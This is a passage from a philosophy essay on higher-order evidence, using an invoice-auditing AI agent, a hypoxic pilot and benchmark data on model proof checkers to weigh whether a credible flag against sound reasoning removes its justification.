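Now suppose that the developer runs an automated checker on the reasoning behind each output. The checker catches 90 per cent of faulty reasoning and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound reasoning. Conclusions are true in 95 per cent of sound cases and 40 per cent of faulty ones. If *f* is the share of all reasoning that is faulty, Bayes' theorem gives

*P(faulty | flag) = 0.9f / (0.9f + 0.1(1 − f))*

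*P(true | flag) = 0.4 × P(faulty | flag) + 0.95 × P(sound | flag)*

The result depends heavily on *f*, as the counts for 1,000 outputs show.

| | 20% of reasoning faulty | 2% of reasoning faulty |
|---|---|---|
| faulty and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| sound and flagged | 80 | 98 |
| chance that a flagged output is faulty | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| chance that a flagged conclusion is true | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| chance of truth before the flag | 0.84 | 0.94 |

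When 20 per cent of all reasoning is faulty, a flagged piece of reasoning is probably faulty, and its conclusion is only slightly more likely to be true than false. When 2 per cent is faulty, most flags are false alarms. A flag still makes a fault about eight times as likely as it was before, which may justify another look, but it would be odd to call the flag a good reason to distrust the reasoning. With these error rates, flagged reasoning is more likely to be faulty than sound only if more than 10 per cent of all reasoning is faulty.

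Adler (2005) gives an example with more extreme numbers in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*. One widget in 1,000 is defective, and a technician, Jones, tests each widget with a detector that gives the wrong result 0.3 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, a reading of "Defect" is right only about a quarter of the time. Jones's colleague Smith stamps every widget "OK" without looking and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for Jones.

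A developer could make the same mistake by choosing a checker for its overall accuracy. If 2 per cent of reasoning is faulty, a checker that approves everything provides no information about any particular output, but it is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the checker in the example above.

Adler would object to using the calculation to limit what Jones can believe. In his view, her method is good and her errors come from noise outside it, so she can know that a particular widget is fine, whereas Smith cannot. This defence is harder to apply to a checker of reasoning, because its mistakes often come from its method.

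The calculation also assumes that, once we know whether the reasoning is sound, the flag gives no further evidence about whether the output is right. Outputs with faulty reasoning must be right 40 per cent of the time, and those with sound reasoning 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the checker flagged them. If the checker is better at spotting serious faults than harmless slips, this assumption fails, and flagged outputs will be right less often than the calculation predicts.

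*Reasoning Jury* (2026) gives some reason to expect the seriousness of a flagged fault to matter. A panel of models reviewed solutions by one model, Nemotron 3 Super, to mathematics competition problems, and classed some of the defects it found as fatal. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 flagged defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while those with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. The model answered 80 per cent of the problems correctly, so solutions with right answers contained about 45 per cent of all the flagged defects but only about 23 per cent of the fatal ones. A developer who knows how serious the alleged fault is should therefore use separate figures for fatal and minor faults.

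### Right answers reached by faulty steps

The calculation used an invented figure for how often faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer. Many studies report a different quantity, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains a faulty step.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from 12 open models. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution, and at least three had to agree. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions during annotation, mostly because the experts couldn't agree. The first column of figures below comes from the paper, and the second is calculated from its counts.

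| Problems | Right answers that have a faulty step | Faulty solutions that have a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 34% |

On harder problems, models more often reached the right answer despite an error. The second column depends on how often the models were right, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately took equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model answered 80 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems correctly and 51.8 per cent of its right answers still had a faulty step, then out of 1,000 solutions, about 414 would be faulty with a right answer and 200 faulty with a wrong one. About 67 per cent of its faulty solutions would therefore still reach the right answer, so a developer can't apply the study's 34 per cent to a model that is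 right much more often.

The definition of a fault makes an even bigger difference. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models and found flaws behind 50 to 69 per cent of right answers, depending on the model. On GSM8K the average was 55.4 per cent, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found 3.5 per cent. The newer study counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality, while the older one required experts to agree on a particular error. The models also differed, but a gap this large suggests the studies were counting different things.

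In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied models answering questions from supplied documents, a task closer to an audit than mathematics is. They counted a step as faulty if the documents didn't support it. Among the solutions with at least one faulty step, 49.5 per cent still reached the right answer. That figure may not hold for ordinary outputs, because the researchers chose these 437 solutions for having divided automated judges. One of their categories, the "overreaching claim", covers conclusions stronger than the premises support, and the step from "same identifier" to "paid twice" would fit it well.

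The overall rates of right answers and good reasoning don't show how often the two occur together. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam of 60 tasks. They gave the right answer 62.2 per cent of the time, and graders judged their reasoning equivalent to the reference solution 57.9 per cent of the time. Although these totals are close, they are compatible with anything from 7 to 68 per cent of right answers having reasoning that didn't match the reference. Reasoning that differs from the reference may also be sound.

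When the researchers added a misleading passage to the exam questions, right answers fell to 49.1 per cent and matching reasoning to 45.9 per cent. A developer who tested the models only on clean questions would overestimate their reliability on documents full of irrelevant detail.

### How accurate the checkers are

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested how well models could find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. OpenAI's o1-mini did best. On Omni-MATH it found the first error in 74.8 per cent of faulty solutions and accepted 91.7 per cent of sound ones, rates not far from those of the imagined checker. GPT-4o's figures were 45.2 and 65.6 per cent. Both models may have detected faulty solutions more often than these figures show, because pointing to the wrong step counted as a failure.

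Written proofs are harder to check than solutions with a numerical answer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three collections of human-graded, olympiad-level proofs. Two of the collections came from a 2025 study by Mahdavi and colleagues. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

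The checker's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues say this confirms Mahdavi and colleagues' finding that checkers are sensitive to prompts. So a developer can't assume that a model's reported error rates hold for a checker that uses the same model with different instructions.

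The mistakes also followed patterns. Sometimes a checker repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it invented the missing part of an argument and gave the proof credit for it. Running the same checker again may reproduce the same mistake, especially if it is biased towards outputs from its own model.

The most demanding of these tests is the more recent *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models 888 proofs of university-level problems. Experts had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The table puts three of the measured rates into the earlier formula. Its fourth column shows how much a flag multiplies the odds that a proof is invalid.

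| Checker | Invalid proofs flagged | Valid proofs flagged | Effect on the odds | P(faulty given flag), 20% faulty | P(faulty given flag), 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imagined checker | 90% | 10% | × 9 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 21.1% | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | × 8.2 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | × 10.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

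Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but its flags are the strongest reason for doubt among the three real checkers because it so rarely flagged a valid proof. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many invalid proofs, but even if 20 per cent of proofs were invalid, a proof it flagged would still be more likely valid than not. When no flag is raised, GPT-5.5 provides the stronger evidence. Its approval would lower the chance of a fault from 20 to about 8 per cent, while approval by Claude Opus 4.8 would lower it only to about 14. A high rate of catching errors therefore doesn't show that a checker's flags are a good reason for distrust, and a developer judging a flag also needs to know how often the checker flags sound work.

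These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated automated checks had produced mixed results. Newer models may also do better.

Kong and colleagues had their own checker accept a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it. This catches more errors, but it also makes a flag weaker evidence of a fault. If the imagined checker ran eight times and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag 57 per cent of sound reasoning at least once. With 20 per cent of reasoning faulty, an objection from at least one of the eight passes would then mean only a 30 per cent chance of a fault, compared with 69 per cent for a flag from a single pass. Real passes make some of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the developer still needs to know how many times the checker ran.

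Even measuring false alarms can be difficult. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Even with eight attempts per paper, the checkers missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. The authors may not have found or reported every mistake, so some of those objections may have been right, and their number is only an upper limit on the false alarms.

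A checker can also correctly reject an output but misidentify the fault. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1 per cent when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to agree with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections came with an explanation that failed this test. A developer who checks the alleged error and finds nothing wrong has answered that objection, but the proof may still have a fault elsewhere.

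## Why a well-founded flag is said to remove justification

The invoice case can't settle whether the descent principle is true, because the flagged pattern really is bad. The principle needs its own defence for cases in which a credible but misleading warning casts doubt on good reasoning. Aisha's case is one example. In another, Agolli's software agent soundly inferred that an attacker could exploit a library function, and a reliable evaluator then wrongly questioned its investigation.

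Philosophers have several arguments that such a belief loses its justification anyway. These arguments depend on one another more than they first seem to.

### Believing what one judges unsupported

Suppose the software agent accepts the warning and judges that it isn't justified in believing the function can be exploited. If it keeps the belief, it is epistemically akratic. Many philosophers think this combination is never rational, and that thought yields an argument for the descent principle:

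1. A well-founded flag can justify someone in judging that their belief in p is unjustified.
2. Nobody can be justified in believing p while also being justified in judging that belief unjustified.
3. So a well-founded flag can leave someone without justification for believing p.

Much of the view's appeal comes from how odd akrasia sounds, that is, believing something while also believing that one has no justification for it. If an agent reported "an attacker can exploit this function, but I have no justification for thinking so", its reader would not know what to do with the first half of the sentence. Feldman rejected akrasia in 2005, in circumstances like Aisha's. Agolli adds Smithies and Greco, who also consider it irrational, but for different reasons. Smithies argues that people have access to whether their beliefs are justified.

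The obvious reply is that the wide-scope norm forbids combining the belief with the self-doubt but doesn't settle which one the agent should give up. The argument counts against the belief only on the assumption that a misleading flag can justify the self-doubt. On the right-reason view, the correct response to the first-order evidence stays correct, so the agent should give up a misleading doubt about it. The source code does support the agent's conclusion, and the agent's mistake is to judge that it doesn't. Titelbaum, who defends a view of this kind, holds that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smithies also thinks that an ideally rational person would never be wrong about what is rational. So two firm opponents of akrasia reject the conclusion that other philosophers draw from the ban on it. To reach that conclusion,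 one has to show that an agent can be justified in believing a reliable evaluator who is wrong. That seems plausible, since people are often justified in believing reliable sources that turn out to be wrong, but the ban on akrasia doesn't establish it.

Aisha's case also needs a different version of the argument. Her altitude gives her only even odds of having reasoned correctly, which is too little to justify the judgment that her belief *is* unsupported. A principle called Rational Reflection covers this sort of uncertainty:

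*confidence in p, on the supposition that the rational confidence in p is n, should be n*

Aisha thinks it 50 per cent likely that the gauges support "enough fuel" to degree 0.99, and 50 per cent likely that they support "not enough" to the same degree, which would make the rational confidence in "enough" 0.01. Her own confidence should be the weighted average:

*0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5*

Because Rational Reflection has counterexamples, several philosophers accept that akrasia is sometimes rational. Horowitz, one of the best-known critics of akrasia, makes an exception when people can expect their evidence to point away from the truth. Aisha has no reason to expect her gauges to do so.

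### A perfect record built from disputed beliefs

Horowitz's main objection is that akrasia would let people use their own beliefs to dismiss a warning about their reasoning. Suppose Aisha makes ten flights at the same altitude, works out each time whether she has enough fuel, and keeps her belief each time despite the warning. She can then check her answers against what she believes about the fuel. They always match, so she counts ten right answers out of ten. A pilot with an even chance of being right on each flight would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts, so Aisha concludes that the altitude doesn't affect her.

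Something has clearly gone wrong, because she would have scored ten out of ten however badly she had reasoned. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Agolli traces its use in this debate to Elga and Horowitz. As an argument for the descent principle, it runs as follows:

1. If Aisha's flagged belief about the fuel is justified, then so is her belief that she got the answer right on that flight.
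2. If she is justified in believing this about every flight, she is justified in believing that her record is perfect.
3. If she is justified in believing that her record is perfect, she is justified in concluding that the altitude doesn't impair her.
4. She is not justified in concluding that.
5. So her flagged beliefs about the fuel were not all justified.

The procedure looks no better when a pilot who in fact reasoned well follows it, because she still learns nothing about what the altitude does to her. This seems to be a problem for someone who thinks that Aisha's beliefs survive the warning, even if they point out that only such a pilot would have justified beliefs to start from.

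Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel is in her tank. Each day for ten days she reads the gauge, believes it and records that it was correct. At the end she concludes that it is reliable. A more promising reply accepts that her beliefs about the fuel are justified but rejects one of the later steps in her reasoning. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) examines the drawbacks of this reply in a similar case.

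Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, but not in believing that the gauge is correct. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so she can see that if the tank *is* full, the gauge must be correct. Barnett finds it hard to say what attitude other than belief she could justifiably take, since she can hardly be undecided about something that she can see must be true if her other beliefs are. He allows that some inferences of this kind can't give anyone *new* justification. For example, someone looking at a red wall can't use its colour to rule out a white wall under red light. But that person plausibly already has other grounds for ruling out the red light, whereas Roxanne has no other grounds for trusting the gauge. Blocking the final step instead is also awkward, because Roxanne could then believe that the gauge made no errors in ten days but couldn't conclude that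 it is reliable.

Bootstrapping is a problem because the record comes from the same source as the conclusions it is meant to check. If the invoice agent checked its 200 conclusions by looking at the identifiers again, it would find all 200 correct. The developer found only 110 correct by using the bank's records, which don't depend on the identifiers. Agolli likewise says that relying on an agent's record of keeping or dropping conclusions isn't bootstrapping if someone has compared that record with the facts. If Aisha measured her remaining fuel after each landing and found that she had been right every time, she would have a real reason to think that the altitude didn't affect her.

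### Setting the challenged reasoning aside

Aisha doesn't need ten flights to argue her way out of the warning. She could reason like this on the first one: "The gauges show that I have enough fuel, and that is what I concluded, so I can't be hypoxic." Christensen's principle of Independence rules out both this shortcut and the longer procedure, and it also supports a more direct argument:

1. Aisha must judge the warning without relying on her fuel calculation.
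2. Without that calculation, she has only the record of other pilots at this altitude, which gives her even odds of being right.
3. Someone who should give their own reasoning even odds isn't justified in believing its conclusion outright.
4. So Aisha isn't justified in believing that she has enough fuel.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that ignoring evidence is irrational, and that Independence makes it too easy to be rational. Imagine a second pilot, Ben, who reads the same gauges, makes a mistake in the calculation and concludes that he doesn't have enough fuel. Both pilots then notice their altitude, set their calculations aside and settle on 50 per cent confidence. Ben now seems exactly as rational as Aisha, even though he miscalculated.

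Christensen replies that two people can end up equally confident without being equally rational. Ben responded properly to his altitude but not to his gauges, whereas Aisha responded properly to both. This answers the charge that Independence forgives mistakes, but it doesn't explain why Aisha should stop using good readings she still has. Defenders usually respond by returning to the shortcut above, saying that if the gauges still counted in full, Aisha could use them to dismiss any warning. Kelly has argued that such dogmatism isn't always irrational. People who find Aisha's shortcut absurd therefore have a strong reason to accept Independence, but this argument won't persuade anyone else.

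It is also hard to say exactly what a person must set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one piece of evidence can have several effects, only some of which are under challenge. The invoice agent shouldn't use the matching identifiers to conclude that the company paid twice, but it has to use them to recognise that this conclusion is the kind the developer flagged. Facts about the reasoning can matter too. In Elga's account of disagreement, people can consider how much coffee each of them has had, how absurd they find the other person's answer, and whether the problem invites a mistake that one of them often makes.

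### Matching confidence to reliability

Independence limits what Aisha can rely on, but by itself doesn't settle how confident she should be. Elga proposed a rule for this in 2007, for cases in which an adviser disagrees:

*Equal weight view: one's probability of being right should equal the probability that one would have given to being right before thinking the question through, on the supposition that a disagreement would arise in these circumstances.*

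Roger White drew a more general rule from it, which doesn't mention disagreement:

*Calibration Rule: if one concludes p from any evidence, one's confidence in p should equal the reliability that one expected of oneself about p beforehand.*

In Hypoxia, the rule lowers Aisha's confidence from about 0.99 to 0.5. In the invoice case, it sets confidence in the conclusion at 0.55, whatever the model's own confidence was. The descent principle follows if outright belief requires confidence of more than 0.55. But a flag showing that a pattern was right 97 per cent of the time, when everyone had assumed 99, would lower confidence slightly and probably leave the belief justified. So calibration supports the descent principle only when the flag lowers expected reliability below the level outright belief requires, and it doesn't determine what that level is.

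The Calibration Rule is also too simple, because it ignores how likely p was to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Yoaav Isaacs with the point that estimates of reliability have to include base rates. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows how this works by treating a person's judgment like a reading from an instrument. Let *r* be the chance that the instrument reads "p" when p is true, and suppose it has the same chance of reading "not p" when p is false. Then

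*P(p | reads "p") = P(p) × r ÷ [P(p) × r + (1 − P(p)) × (1 − r)]*

When *r* is 0.5, the right-hand side equals P(p). An instrument that does no better than chance provides no information, so the person should return to their earlier confidence. If Aisha was 80 per cent confident before she looked at the gauges, because she remembered filling the tank, the warning should take her back to 80 per cent. It should take her to 50 only if she started there. This is consistent with the descent principle, because her remaining confidence is based on her memory rather than on the flagged calculation.

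The invoice figure of 0.55 is the share of "paid twice" conclusions that proved true. It already includes the base rate, which was 5 per cent of all pairs of entries, so it isn't a value of *r*. A developer who put it into the formula as *r* would count the base rate twice and get a chance of only 6 per cent. It would also be wrong to apply the 55 per cent to a ledger with a different base rate. A match multiplied the odds of a duplicate by about 23. If that held in a ledger where only 1 per cent of pairs were duplicates, a match would raise the chance to about 19 per cent.

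Treating judgments as readings works well for ordinary instruments, including a person's eyesight, but it runs into trouble with reasoning, as *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains. Before take-off, Aisha can ask how likely she would be to have enough fuel if the gauges gave certain readings. Suppose the answer is 0.99. If she also supposes that she will be short of oxygen when she reads them, the answer is still 0.99, because her oxygen supply doesn't affect the fuel. Under the standard Bayesian rule, people who learn something should adopt the confidence they previously had on the supposition that it was true, so Aisha should stay at 0.99 even after learning that she is short of oxygen.

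Dropping to 0.5 also looks bad by her own earlier standards. Before the flight, she would expect the belief that the gauges alone support to be more accurate than the belief that her total evidence is supposed to support. So a defender of calibration has to let her reason from the fact *that she concluded* "enough fuel" while leaving out the gauge readings, which Independence would allow. As long as her doubt is about what it is rational to believe, the paper finds no coherent way to treat reasoning as an instrument and still conclude that she should drop to 0.5. It suggests describing such cases without that kind of doubt.

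Calibration therefore adds a number to the case for the descent principle but little independent support, because anyone who agrees with Kelly about the gauges has little reason to accept that number.

### A long chain of correct steps

Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, starts from a case with no special warning about anyone's reasoning. Closure is the intuitive principle that someone who correctly deduces a conclusion from justified beliefs is justified in believing that conclusion. It has familiar exceptions when there are many premises. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person may be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose, because the small risk attached to each premise adds up.

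Schechter's example has only one premise, so there are no separate premises whose risks could add up. Someone starts from a single justified belief and makes a very long series of simple deductions, all of them correct. To put illustrative figures on it, suppose there are 1,000 steps and the person knows that they get 99.9 per cent of such steps right. If slips are independent, the chance of getting through without one is

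*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

The argument is then:

1. The starting belief is justified, and the person performs every step competently.
2. Someone who knows that they occasionally slip should think it likely that so long a chain contains a slip.
3. Someone who should think this isn't justified in believing the conclusion.
4. So justification was lost along the way, although every step was competent.

With these figures, a chain of 20 steps would be 98 per cent likely to contain no slips, and the chance falls below one half at 693 steps. The chance that the conclusion is true may be higher than the 37 per cent, since a faulty chain can end in a true conclusion, as many of the models' mathematics solutions did. But a person with no other evidence for the conclusion still shouldn't be very confident in it.

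If the argument works, good reasoning from a justified starting point isn't enough for a justified conclusion, as the descent principle also implies about Aisha. Schechter begins with two cases that are closer to flags. In one, the world's twenty best logicians tell you that a rule you use is incorrect. In the other, a reliable source says that a pill you took makes people mistake invalid inferences for valid ones. Both warnings are misleading, but he thinks either would make your conclusion unjustified. Closure can be defended against these cases by adding an exception for people who have reason to think their deduction went wrong. That exception doesn't cover the long chain, because the person has no particular reason to doubt any one step.

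Even the simplest inferences are open to such doubts. In a later paper, *Epistemic Characterizations of Validity and Level-Bridging Principles*, Schechter considers the step from "A" to "A or B". Someone could have strong but misleading evidence that they have a condition that makes them confuse "and" with "or", and that evidence could defeat the support that "A" gives to "A or B".

The closest reply to the long chain comes from applying Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge to justification. On this view, self-doubt removes a person's justification for believing that they are justified, but the original belief stays justified. Schechter answers with an example from Christensen. A man adds up his chequebook correctly and checks the sum several times, but he knows he has often made mistakes even after checking. It would be irresponsible for him to make expensive purchases based on that total.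 If his belief were justified, he might have an excuse for checking again, but an excuse wouldn't explain why he is at fault if he *doesn't*.

How convincing this answer is depends on what justification is. Schechter says he has epistemic responsibility in mind, and on that understanding his answer is good. A reliabilist could agree that the man should check again and still say that his belief was justified all along, if his method was in fact reliable. Careful people also double-check well-justified beliefs when a mistake would be serious, so a duty to check doesn't always mean that the belief is unjustified.

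### Distrust and the threat of scepticism

The long chain raises a worry for anyone who accepts these arguments, because the doubt that undermines its conclusion is very ordinary. Everybody knows that they make mistakes, and if such doubts can remove justification, it isn't obvious that any belief is safe. Schechter considers a version of this objection in which people should allow for mistakes in applying every rule they use, including the rule for allowing for mistakes, so there seems to be no rule they can simply follow. He answers that people should check their reasoning as much as is reasonable given their limited powers, and can then follow some rules unchecked. Too much checking might introduce more mistakes than it removes. He also thinks that those with greater cognitive powers have to check more.

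Another way to limit the doubt is to argue that people can't rationally distrust their own most basic rules. The argument goes back to David Lewis, who compared such distrust to a consumer magazine that rates itself as less reliable than a rival. The magazine would be recommending its own verdicts while advising readers not to trust them. Schechter finds the argument striking but doubts its conclusion. If you watched a video of someone who repeatedly blunders with a basic rule of reasoning, you would conclude that this person's rule is unreliable. If Lewis's argument worked, you would have to withdraw that conclusion on discovering that the person is you, which seems absurd. Even if the argument works, it doesn't rule out the doubt in the long chain, because that doubt is about misapplying good rules.

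The descent principle has a simpler protection in that it requires a good reason to *distrust* a pattern. Suppose the invoice agent uses 40 inference patterns and the developer has audited three of them, one of which failed. Under the descent principle, only conclusions resting solely on the failed pattern lose their justification. If the principle instead required a good independent reason to *trust* each pattern, conclusions resting on any of 38 patterns would be unjustified, including 37 unaudited patterns that nobody has found fault with.

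The stricter principle would also undermine the flag. To compare the agent's conclusions with the bank's records, the developer relied on eyesight, memory and arithmetic, and probably had no independent evidence that all of them were working properly that day. If the developer needed such evidence first, the finding of 90 errors would be unjustified too, and the flag would not be well-founded.

Elga's discussion of moral beliefs shows the same difference. He argues that someone who set aside all their moral beliefs in order to assess them would have too little left to judge whether those beliefs were reliable. They would therefore have no good independent reason to trust or distrust the beliefs. The beliefs stay justified if losing justification requires a reason for distrust, but they all lose their justification if keeping it requires a reason for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy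 reports that this is why Vavova and Christensen prefer the version of Independence that requires a reason for thinking oneself mistaken.

That restriction doesn't settle every case. A reason to doubt *all* of one's reasoning would defeat itself, since one would have to use reasoning to accept it. Some philosophers conclude that such universal doubt is impossible, but it is unclear how broad a doubt can become before it stops making sense. The line between distrust and lack of trust isn't perfectly sharp either. Knowing that one slips once in 1,000 steps is a positive reason for doubt, but it is far too weak to threaten a single step, though strong enough to threaten a conclusion that depends on 1,000 of them. The descent principle therefore needs a reason for doubt that is both positive and strong enough to threaten the conclusion in question.

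The argument from bootstrapping shows a drawback of the restriction. Nobody has warned Roxanne about her fuel gauge, and she merely lacks a reason to trust it, yet her procedure seems as bad as Aisha's. Barnett's explanation is that people are justified in trusting a source only if they already have justification for thinking it reliable, so Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the gauge. This is a version of the stricter principle, and it probably implies that Alston's newspaper reader, who had never thought about whether the paper was reliable, was unjustified too.

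Someone who wants the descent principle without the stricter one may therefore have to say that Roxanne was justified in believing that her tank was full and went wrong only when she began to count successes. But then an opponent can say that Aisha's belief about the fuel was also justified, and that her mistake was to use it as evidence of her own reliability. The defender can reply that Aisha, unlike Roxanne, had a reason for distrust from the start. But bootstrapping alone doesn't show that this reason removes her justification for the belief about the fuel, rather than just preventing her from using that belief to dismiss the warning. The defender still needs Independence or something like it to show that.

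## Why justification is said to survive the flag

Suppose the invoice agent also audits a bakery. It has learned from the manual for the bakery's ledger that every identifier stands for a single invoice and every entry records a completed payment. It finds two entries with the same identifier and concludes that the bakery paid the invoice twice, which this time does follow.

The developer doesn't know this. In the original ledger, the agent had treated identifiers as unique although the manual gave it no good reason to, and 90 of the 200 conclusions in the sample were wrong. So the developer flags the bakery conclusion too, and reasonably but mistakenly warns the agent that its evidence probably doesn't support it.

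Under the descent principle, the bakery conclusion is now unjustified. Many philosophers would disagree with the principle about cases like this, where someone has a good reason to distrust an inference that was in fact sound. None of their views implies that the original invoice conclusion is justified, because the evidence never supported it well enough.

### The evidence still supports the conclusion

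The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one argument against the principle using a version of Aisha's case in which her gauges entail that she has enough fuel. Applied to the bakery, it runs as follows:

1. Before the flag, the agent's evidence entails that the bakery paid twice.
2. The flag adds to this evidence and takes nothing away, so the evidence still entails that the bakery paid twice.
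3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So after the flag, rationality still requires the agent to believe that the bakery paid twice.
5. After the flag, rationality requires the agent to suspend judgment.
6. So rationality requires the agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

Step 2 is easiest to defend when the evidence entails the conclusion. New information can weaken ordinary evidence, as learning about the red light weakens the evidence from the wall's appearance, but evidence that entails a conclusion still entails it when premises are added. Christensen and others argue that the same conflict arises with weaker kinds of support.

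A defender of the descent principle could reject step 2 by saying that the agent no longer possesses its original reasons, as *Dispossessing Defeat* proposes. Step 3 is also open to doubt, because Schechter's long chain of deductions suggests that people don't always have to believe what their evidence entails.

Level-splitters reject step 5 instead. They think the agent may go on believing that the bakery paid twice, because the evidence about the payments supports that. Given the developer's warning, the agent should also believe that its reasoning was probably faulty, but the warning doesn't affect what it should believe about the payments. The encyclopedia lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson among the view's defenders.

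Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, accepts that the agent would then be akratic. She argues that even if people should believe that they ought to stop doing something, it doesn't follow that they ought to stop. Similarly, a woman with a bad accountant might reasonably believe that she doesn't have to file a tax return, but she still has to.

What the law requires of her doesn't depend on what she has reason to believe about it, but justification does depend on what people have reason to believe. Defenders of the descent principle think this includes the reasons people have to believe they reasoned badly. Level-splitters reply that such reasons bear on a different belief.

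### The unmarked clock

If akrasia were always irrational, level-splitting would be false. In Williamson's best-known example of apparently rational akrasia, Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock with only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand points to 20 minutes past the hour, but she can't see its position precisely. She should be most confident that it points to 20, less confident in 19 and 21, and less confident still in positions further away. She can work this out by thinking about the set-up.

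To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that she should always be 50 per cent confident in the hand's true position and 25 per cent confident in each neighbouring one. With the hand at 20, she should therefore be 50 per cent confident in 20. But she can also ask how confident it is rational for her to be. If the hand is at 20, the answer is 0.5. If it is at 19 or 21, the answer is only 0.25, since 20 would then be a neighbouring position. Her estimate is the weighted average:

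*0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375*

So Chloe is rational to have a confidence of 0.5 even though she estimates that the rational confidence is 0.375. She can tell that her confidence isn't too low and may well be too high, although it is exactly right.

This conflicts with Rational Reflection, which requires Chloe to be 50 per cent confident that the hand is at 20, on the supposition that 0.5 is the rational confidence to have. But 0.5 is the rational confidence only if the hand is at 20, so on that supposition she should be certain that it is.

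Elga responded by changing the principle so that people should defer to what an ideally rational thinker would believe on learning that they were ideally rational. Such a thinker could also work out where the hand was, which removes the conflict but leaves Chloe's akrasia permissible. Others, including Robert Stalnaker and Smithies, reject the example because they deny that anyone can be rationally uncertain about what their evidence is or what it supports.

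If the example works, it refutes the claim that akrasia is never rational, which was a premise of one argument for the descent principle. But it doesn't show that akrasia would be rational in the bakery case. Unlike Chloe, the agent in that case can't explain why the rational confidence would be a poor guide to the truth. Horowitz allows akrasia only when people can expect their evidence to mislead them, as Chloe can. Weatherson, among others, argues that this exception is too narrow. Unless the exception should be much wider, level-splitters need a separate argument for cases like the bakery and Hypoxia.

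### Giving up the doubt instead

On the right-reason view of Titelbaum and Smithies, an ideally rational agent would keep the bakery conclusion and give up the doubt.

Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, explains how Titelbaum would restrict the rules of rational belief. A very trusting rule might require people to believe whatever others tell them. With Titelbaum's restriction, it would become:

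*If someone tells you x, believe x, unless x contradicts a truth about what rationality requires.*

Titelbaum thinks all such rules must have a restriction of this kind, though he isn't committed to this particular rule. In the bakery case, the developer warns the agent that its evidence doesn't support "paid twice". The warning contradicts a truth about what rationality requires, so the agent should reject it. In the original ledger, the same warning would be correct and the agent should accept it.

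According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Titelbaum allows that rational people can be uncertain about which situation they are in. Under the restriction, the agent could therefore take seriously a warning that it had misread one of the identifiers, but not a warning that the identifiers, read correctly, fail to support its conclusion.

The main objection is that this is as dogmatic as Aisha's shortcut for dismissing the warning about her altitude. Christensen, whom Bradley quotes, imagines remaining certain of a rule of rationality that many respected colleagues reject. He would have to think himself only moderately reliable in philosophy generally but especially immune from error on this topic. The agent would similarly have to treat itself as especially immune from error about the bakery, despite its 90 errors elsewhere.

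Bradley also questions Titelbaum's claim that evidence can count against a true rule of rationality but never outweigh it. If some evidence can count against the rule, he asks, why couldn't stronger evidence outweigh it?

Another reply, besides Kelly's defence of dogmatism, is that the right-reason view describes the correct response but gives no method for finding it. An agent that rejected every warning it disagreed with would also reject the correct warning about the original ledger. It would be misapplying the view, much as someone can get a sum wrong even though it has a right answer.

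This reply avoids inconsistency, but it makes the view much less useful to anyone judging an output. The agent may be equally confident about both ledgers, and an instruction to trust sound reasoning won't help it tell them apart.

### A regress of rules

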